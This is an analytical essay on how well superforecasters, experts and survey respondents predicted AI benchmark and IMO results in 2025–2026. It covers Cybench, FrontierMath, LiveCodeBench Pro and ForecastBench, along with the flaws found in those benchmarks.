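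Davies (2025) reported that only Google had formally entered, and the IMO's president confirmed its score. OpenAI chose and organised its own markers, who had to agree unanimously on each mark. Google's official result covers only the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that the IMO said it couldn't validate the companies' methods.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing AI results with each other or with those of human contestants. He argued that a team of students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them days per problem, rewrote the questions, let them work together, or submitted only the best of six attempts. A leader could also quietly withdraw the team after a bad result. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises a related worry about official certification, since human contestants' marks are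 published even when they score zero on a problem. Quiet withdrawals matter less for the forecasts, which were about whether any AI could win gold, but they make success look more reliable than it may be.

Yudkowsky won the bet under Christiano's rules. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, since neither system solved Problem 6, but wrong about the most likely route to gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would have a lucky year, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. The formal systems were slower, taking days, and needed specially written problem statements. The start-up Harmonic published Lean proofs of five problems, and ByteDance solved four. No system would yet have won under the Grand Challenge's rules in July 2025.

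The choice of problems may also have made gold easier for AI to win. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already available before the contest, solved one problem of medium difficulty when allowed four attempts and came fairly close on two others. Even so, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that prediction markets had priced gold as unlikely that year.

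A year later, AI solved all six problems. In July 2026, the Chinese social media company RedNote announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had achieved a perfect score of 42 points. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, called this the first by an AI. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other models and reported 42 points for each. In January, Ajeya Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), had given AI about an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem.

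### Ten years early, or one point short

The July 2025 result came about ten years before the superforecasters' median forecast and five years before the experts'. In October 2022, the superforecasters expected an AI gold medal to take nearly 13 years and the experts nearly eight, but it took two years and nine months.

These figures can't be compared directly with errors in percentage points. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast of 52% on MATH for June 2025 was 46 points too low but only about two years late, because the record had passed 52% by May 2023. Errors in dates can also run to decades, with no limit like the 100 points that caps an error in a score.

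Dates also depend on where the threshold lies. With one more point in 2024, earned within the time limit, Google would have won gold a year sooner with essentially the same technology, and the superforecasters would have been off by 11 years. If gold had required 36 points in 2025, the date might have slipped to 2026.

Scoring rules avoid part of this problem because they depend on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the logarithmic and Brier penalties for the forecast probabilities of gold by 2025.

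| Forecaster | Probability | Log penalty | Log penalty had there been no gold | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.53 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 2.45 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.69 under the logarithmic rule and 0.25 under Brier's. The superforecasters' penalty is so high because of their confidence, and their median year doesn't determine it. A forecaster with the same median of 2035 but a 16% chance of gold by 2025 would have been as many years off and received less than half the logarithmic penalty.

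A single penalty of 3.77 doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. The superforecasters scored 1.32 points worse than the experts, but would have scored 0.07 points better if no AI had won gold. To make up the difference, they would need about 20 similar questions on which the event didn't happen, with both groups giving the same probabilities each time.

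## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

The XPT participants made their forecasts almost two years before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. The first large round of forecasts after o1 was an online survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. Respondents forecast what scores on five difficult benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents.

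The respondents' median forecasts were much closer to the results than the Hypermind crowd's had been in 2021, and one was too high. But in December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model. People who answered before the announcement gave very different forecasts for mathematics from those who answered after it. The overall median for mathematics looks accurate but matches neither group's forecasts.

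### Who answered

The organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. After 2025 ended, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers.

The survey asked respondents for the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The median AI expert in XPT had given only a 3% chance, but that was for a narrower outcome, extinction by 2100.

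The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, mostly because they already followed AI news. Hypermind had attracted people with prize money, and XPT had recruited its participants.

### The five benchmarks and the results

- **RE-Bench** consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as improving a version of GPT-2. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, scores the starting code as 0 and an expert's solution as 1, and a better solution can score more than 1.
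- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which a model has to fix by editing the code.
- **Cybench** consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, on which the fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours.
- **OSWorld** consists of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, of which computer science students completed 72.4%.
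- **FrontierMath** consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days.

The last column of the table covers respondents who added an 80% credible interval to their forecast.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
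| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 (own scale) | | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points. Only the Cybench error was comparable in size to the errors of earlier years. In log-odds, it was about half Hypermind's miss on MATH for June 2022 and larger than either of Hypermind's misses on MMLU.

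The intervals were also about the right width. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, when 80% would be ideal. This is encouraging but weak evidence of calibration, because there were only five results, mostly from the same few models. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave an interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

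### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench Verified too high

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found two common reasons for low forecasts on Cybench. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies not to publicize good results, because a model that wins hacking contests might also help with real attacks and bring the company more scrutiny.

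The second reason was sensible in principle, because the question, like the earlier ones on MATH, counted only reported scores. But Anthropic did report a high score for its Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the survey and reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence, notes that the model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had reimplemented, out of 40 in the full test. On a test this small, a forecast that misses by 20 percentage points is off by about eight tasks.

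Respondents who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that coding problems suit reasoning models, and that companies work especially hard on this benchmark because they advertise their results on it. Some forecast scores near 90% because they thought scores usually climb fast once a model can solve more than half of a benchmark.

Epoch AI's analyst agreed with all of this and was puzzled that scores stopped at 81%. Faulty questions didn't seem to be the cause, since estimates of their share ranged from 5% to 10%. In Epoch AI's own tests, the models had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined. A new model may solve problems that no earlier model could, but this was a lot to expect within a year.

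### FrontierMath before and after o3

Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, aiming for about a quarter at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. A program can check every answer, such as a whole number or a matrix, and the designers wanted less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. Unlike at the IMO, it doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can sometimes reach the right one by an informal argument.

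The survey materials gave respondents good reasons to expect slow progress. The best score was 2%, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, had scored 1%. Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had called the problems exceptionally challenging. Then, less than two months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems.

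Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI reports that the first group's median forecast for FrontierMath was "around 30% below" the eventual result and the second group's was about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% (their estimate, allowing for a limit on cost) had already exceeded the first group's median. The two medians were therefore about 11% and 50%.

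| Group | Approximate median | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 11% | 40.7% | +30 | +1.7 |
| After o3 | 50% | 40.7% | −9 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The first group's error is close to Hypermind's error of 1.94 on MATH. These people knew that reasoning models existed, worked in or followed the field, and expected rapid progress, yet within weeks OpenAI announced a higher score than they expected for the end of the following year. If OpenAI had waited until late January, the survey would have recorded another large underprediction. The near-perfect 40% depends on how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

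Cotra made her forecasts on 13 December, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts were too low only on FrontierMath and too high on nearly all the other benchmarks, but she still finished third.

The second group's overestimate is easier to understand, since Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025. He expected the score to pass 50% comfortably and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because models seemed likely to master the undergraduate and graduate problems. He later decided that he had given too much weight to o3's jump in score and that the difficulty levels didn't match how hard the problems were for models.

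Errors in the benchmark may be a better explanation. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after correcting 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removing 5, so only about 57% of the old problems had been sound. If models could get no credit on the others, a score of 40.7% would mean solving 71% of the sound problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held the record at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* appears to show it scoring 67% on the corrected problems. The analyst's forecast of 75% was therefore far above the published score but not far above what models could do.

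The forecasts still have to be judged on the old version, because respondents were asked about that version. But this flaw is much larger than MMLU's, where 6.5% of questions are faulty, and nobody forecasting in January 2025 could have known its size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking hardly changed.

### Starting scores that weren't comparable

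On three of the benchmarks, the starting score that respondents saw differed from the one they needed.

For Cybench, the survey gave 35%, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues hadn't noticed that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. For SWE-bench Verified, many respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. The organisers didn't count this score because, by their account, it took the best of five attempts at each problem. They accepted only single attempts, since a working programmer can't check five fixes against hidden tests, and the best such score in December was 62%. For FrontierMath, the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the survey question was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%.

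On Cybench, respondents started from a score of 35% and forecast 62%, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. If they had expected the same gain but started from the correct score of 45%, they would have forecast 71%.

| Benchmark | Score respondents saw | Comparable score | Median forecast | Forecast from the comparable score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
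| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 50% | 42% | 40.7% |

The adjustment is crude, because respondents did not all start from the same score. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, and others may not have used a starting score. But the adjustment brings all three forecasts closer to the results, removing nearly half of the error in the Cybench forecast and most of the error in the other two. Respondents seem to have judged the pace of progress better than their median forecasts suggest.

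The gap between OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch AI's has several possible causes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the scores may have differed because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI a later set of 290. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a comment by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. The gap had nearly closed by the end of 2025, when OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI had raised its limit on reasoning length tenfold that November, after models kept reaching it.

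OpenAI's access to the benchmark is a separate concern. The company commissioned and owns the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It can see all 290 problems in the later set and the solutions to 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions to check for an unfair advantage. A later OpenAI model solved 42% of those 53 problems and 52% of the rest, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

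### Doubts about two of the final scores

The RE-Bench question covered all seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. If the model had scored 0.6 on each of the other two, its average would have been 0.98. However, nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and either might have scored higher. The forecast of 1.1 was good, but the fact that it was within 0.03 of the result means little.

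Some RE-Bench forecasts were higher than any model could plausibly score. The survey materials listed an estimated maximum score for each task, and these maximums average 1.82. Epoch AI found forecasts above that average and suspected that the respondents hadn't considered the limit.

OSWorld's developers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025 and later reworded about a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The final score of 72.6% is almost identical to the students' 72.4%, but the students had worked on the original tasks. Respondents with low forecasts thought OSWorld would require models to understand images of a screen, which was difficult for language models. Much of the benchmark could be done without the graphical interface, so it was easier than it looked.

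### Two other forecasts of the same benchmarks

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

That is a miss of 10.5 points in a few months, larger than the survey's miss over a year. The starting score may again have been part of the problem, because 72% matches o3's best-of-five result, while the best single-attempt score in early May was 70%. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all the scenario's numerical predictions, which also covered measures such as computing power and company valuations. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario,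 had predicted too little progress on MATH and MMLU in the 2021 Hypermind contest, so a low forecast in one round doesn't necessarily show a lasting bias.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula instead of judgement. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The forecast then takes two steps:

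1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, and extend it to January 2026.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating z into a benchmark score, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))), and read off the score for the projected rating.

Rearranging the second formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = az + b, so the log-odds of the score rise linearly with the rating. Since the rating rises linearly with time, the method in effect extends a trend in log-odds, with the Elo ratings providing more data than one benchmark could. In tests on older models and six other benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 points, but some of those tests involved forecasts only two months ahead, compared with almost a year for the real projections.

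Pimpale and colleagues made two projections where they could. One assumed a simple program that lets the model run commands and edit files, and the other assumed the best published set-ups. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple program and 62.2% with the best set-up.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Projection, simple program | Projection, best set-ups | Result |
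|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | | 1.13 |

The survey asked for the best score by any system, so its forecasts are best compared with the projections for the best set-ups. Those projections missed in the same directions as the survey and by similar amounts. They were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The formula did not account for companies hiding their hacking scores, yet its Cybench projection was only 4 points above the respondents' median. The respondents' worry about secrecy therefore probably explains little of their error on Cybench.

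The respondents' forecasts for RE-Bench were much more accurate than the formula's. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their projections might be too low, because nearly all the models in their data predated reasoning models and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of them. Their best guess was that AI would match the expert score of 1 in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched it about a year earlier than that best guess. Respondents could allow for reasoning models, which the formula couldn't, and many of those with high forecasts cited them.

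### How far the result applies to other forecasters

Nobody gave the same questions to superforecasters or typical machine learning researchers at the same time. The superforecasters in XPT had expected less from AI than the experts did, and the AI Digest respondents probably expected more than either. Their medians could have been accurate because forecasters in general had learned from earlier misses, or because AI enthusiasts' forecasts look good in a year of fast progress.

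Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the second was slightly more accurate, by an amount that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Greater optimism didn't help overall because it made forecasts more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the second group still expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison can't show how a real sceptic would have done.

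*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of predictions published between 2023 and 2025, found that most had overestimated what AI could do in 2025. The reviewer pointed out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive advances. The AI Digest survey drew on a similar group, but its forecasts were more accurate, perhaps because it asked everyone to predict a score on a defined test and showed them recent scores.

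A few people answered the same questions on Metaculus. On RE-Bench, Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) gives 0.933 from 16 forecasters, lower than the survey's 1.1. On FrontierMath, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gives 42.4% from 22 forecasters. These groups are too small to represent forecasters in general, and their members could revise their forecasts during 2025.

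Respondents who expected human-level machines later forecast the benchmarks as well as those who expected them sooner. The survey therefore gives little reason to infer from accurate benchmark forecasts that the respondents' median date of 2030 for such machines is about right, which the AI Futures Project noted they would "naively" suggest. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do every job, if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. Respondents were also less accurate about AI's commercial growth than about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

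## Expert panel forecasts of virology, mathematics, programming and forecasting tests

The AI Digest respondents were mostly people who followed AI closely, so their results don't show how superforecasters or a wider range of experts would have done in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran XPT, has since asked both groups about tests in virology, research mathematics, contest programming and forecasting. In the first three fields, within about a year of the forecast, AI reached the level that the typical expert had expected around 2030 or later, though there is some question about which version of the mathematics test counts. In forecasting, AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, also earlier than expected.

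### Who takes part in LEAP

Three of the questions come from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute started in June 2025. About once a month, LEAP sends five or six questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population.

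LEAP's expert panel is much broader than XPT's, where the AI questions went to 32 AI specialists. More than half of LEAP's experts work in policy or economics and may never have trained a model. This seems to matter little, because forecasts from the four professions rarely differed by a statistically significant amount.

Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters get $1,000. There are also prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or less than nine minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The real times are probably longer, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page. By comparison, XPT participants had typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts.

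People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who decline. Among those who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute gives under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, but the weighting hardly changed the results.

For a benchmark score, each participant gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The "median expert" forecast is the middle one of the experts' own medians. It can hide a lot of disagreement, so Murphy and colleagues also split the total variation into two parts:

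total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' means

Across all the LEAP questions where participants could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The split would be almost the same if half the experts expected a score of 40%, half expected 80%, and each had a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance within each forecast would be 20² = 400, and the variance between experts would also be 400, because each expert's mean would be 20 points from the overall mean of 60%. Many experts may therefore have been right even when the median forecast was wrong.

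### Virology

The virology forecast comes from a separate study of biological risks, which the institute published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters around the start of that year. One question was when an AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs.

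Most of the experts expected a language model to match teams of virologists on the test only after 2030. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the test, then compared OpenAI's o3 with such teams and found that it already did. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so most of the experts' forecasts were more than five years too late.

Individual virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on test questions chosen to suit their own fields, while o3 scored about 44%. The forecast was about matching a team of virologists, which is harder than matching an individual because a team can pool its members' knowledge.

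OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, months before anyone outside the company could test it on virology. The first announcement was mostly about mathematics, programming and science questions, so a biologist had no particular reason to connect it with laboratory work. As with GPT-4 and the 2022 MMLU forecasts, people thought a result was distant when a company already had a model that would soon achieve it.

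### FrontierMath

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, participants forecast the best score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030 on FrontierMath, the benchmark of original mathematics problems that the AI Digest survey had also used. They saw a baseline score of 19%, which Epoch AI had measured for OpenAI's o4-mini in April.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
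| Median of the experts' 25th percentiles | 23.3% | 38.0% | 51.6% |
| Median of the experts' 75th percentiles | 41.3% | 70.0% | 93.0% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'.

The best score at the end of 2025, the first forecast date, was 40.7%. The experts were 9.7 points too low, or 0.42 in log-odds, and the public was 13.7 points too low, or 0.62. The result was a fairly mild surprise for the experts, just below their typical 75th percentile. But they were forecasting only about half a year ahead, and three quarters of them had medians of 37.5% or lower. By August, soon after they answered, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 had already scored 29%.

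One expert with a high forecast had written that scores were rising by about 5 points every couple of months. At that rate, a score of 19% in mid-April would reach 40% by the end of December, which was almost exactly right. Murphy and colleagues note that the actual pace had been slightly slower, at 28 points in the 14 months to August 2025, which would have given about 36%. Either extrapolation would have been more accurate than the median expert's forecast. Many of those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was already over, or that companies had little reason to care about research mathematics. A mathematician on the panel doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, saying it takes a kind of creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language.

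#### What the 23% means

Besides the median of 75% for the end of 2030, the institute reported that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath (score at least 90%) by then. This is the share of experts whose own median was at least 90%, not the probability of saturation. It includes an expert who gave saturation a 55% chance but not one who gave it 45%. Some experts answered exactly 90%, so the institute calculated the share with and without them and averaged the two.

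The experts' probabilities of a very high score must instead be inferred from their percentiles. Half of them put their 75th percentile at 93% or higher, so they gave at least a one in four chance to a score of 93% or more. The typical expert therefore thought saturation was quite possible, though most didn't expect it.

#### The scores of 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released the same month, scored 87% on the part that LEAP had asked about, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That was 12 points above the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

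FrontierMath also has an extra set of research-level problems, Tier 4, which LEAP's question excluded. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives its size as 43 problems after the corrections. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed a best Tier 4 score of 100%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the main set, so a model that solves every Tier 4 problem has probably passed 90% on the main set too. That would mean the 23% of experts were right, but four years too cautious.

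The official result may be very different because, under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will have models tested on the original April 2025 versions. Only about 57% of those were sound, so a model that solved every sound problem and got no credit on the rest would score about 57%. An earlier notice, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Even that lower error rate would limit scores to about 67%.

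Under those rules, a model that gets the mathematics right might be unable to reach the median forecast of 75% for 2030. The forecast of 55% for 2027 would be close to the highest score such a model could get, and one OpenAI model had already solved about half of the original problems before the corrections. The forecasts may turn out too high for the official score, although they were far too low for what models can do on sound problems. The institute may be able to avoid this, since it can ask outside experts to settle the question if testing on the original set isn't possible.

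### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of problems from programming contests, including the international olympiad for school pupils. Its developers keep adding new problems so models can't have seen the answers in training. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

LEAP's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included forecasts of the best score on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, during the survey. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had a score of 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

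The experts had expected that score to come about five years later. Their forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, or 1.1 in log-odds, a slightly larger error than the AI Digest respondents made on Cybench. The institute has said that the question will resolve at 33% or more, because it is about the highest score and later sets of problems can't lower that, even if they are harder.

A commenter on the institute's post objected that this makes the progress look larger than it was. The set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. By the commenter's count, GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI could already do.

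The score is unreliable because the test has only 15 problems. At a score of 33%, the standard error is about 12 points. A model with a true rate of 14% would still solve five or more of the 15 problems about 5% of the time. Since the question is about the best score by any model, and companies test many models, the chance that at least one scores that high by luck is higher than 5%.

Earlier models had scored one in 15, but together they had solved three of the problems. Their individual scores therefore understated what the technology could do, and the jump from 7% to 33% overstates how much better GPT-5.2 was. The combined total doesn't make the experts' forecast of 14% more reasonable, though. That score is about two problems, and anyone who knew that existing models had together solved three should have expected a single model to solve more than two within a year. A combined total can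 be hard for one model to match, as it was on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.2 exceeded this one within weeks.

With so few problems, GPT-5.2's score of 33% is a poor estimate of its ability on hard contest problems. But the score is good evidence that the forecast of 33% for 2030 was too low, because a model needed only five correct answers to reach it, and developers had five more years to improve their models.

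A quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert forecast. So some people with no special background in AI didn't expect progress to be slow, though this doesn't show that superforecasters as a whole expected more than experts.

### ForecastBench

LEAP's fifth wave covered *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests forecasting with 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events. Models can't memorise the answers because nobody knows them when the models respond. At launch, superforecasters did better than the best model.

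The benchmark has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly published figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and are more often about one-off events.

Superforecasters answered a set of questions only once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering new ones ever since. The two groups' raw Brier scores, where lower is better, aren't comparable because some questions are much easier than others. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, getting every answer right is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty, and the comparison depends on how good its estimates of difficulty are. As a simplified example, suppose a typical forecaster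 would score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and 0.20 on the 2026 ones. A superforecaster who scored 0.07 in 2024 beat the typical forecaster by 0.03, while a model that scored 0.16 in 2026 did so by 0.04, so the model comes out ahead despite its worse raw score.

#### When participants expected AI to win

In October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, by a gap that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They also cited a podcast in which Nate Silver, the statistician known for election forecasts, predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

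The institute published the LEAP forecasts on 23 February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that description. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report included a caveat missing from the blog post. Many participants thought an early AI win would mean little, because the benchmark favours machines, and superforecasters were among those who argued this most explicitly. They gave several reasons:

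- Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where a machine can look up a lot of data quickly.
- The human score is fixed at its 2024 level while AI systems keep improving.
- The institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the mark by luck.

The last reason can matter a lot. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than superforecasters, and each had an independent 5% chance of scoring higher by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The real figure would be lower because the systems answer the same questions, so their scores tend to be correlated.

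Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its complaint about the word "bullish" is fair. The superforecasters were predicting a result on a particular test, and some chose an early date precisely because they thought the test was flawed. That was reasonable, because a forecast of a benchmark score should account for the benchmark's quirks, such as the faulty questions in MMLU. But the date of 2028 can't be read as the year when superforecasters expect AI to replace them. At least one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard", because a system would need to know when not to be confident across many odd kinds of question.

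#### Parity in July 2026

Less than five months after the LEAP results, the gap between AI and superforecasters had almost disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

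Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute had not seen any AI do before. In its reply to the February post, Good Judgment had said that the best AI system's error on those questions was almost 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters were apparently still slightly ahead of the AI systems overall, although the differences were not statistically distinguishable. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI systems and had the smallest gap. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The institute itself considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. LEAP's question was whether AI would beat the superforecasters, so on these results it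 was still open in July.

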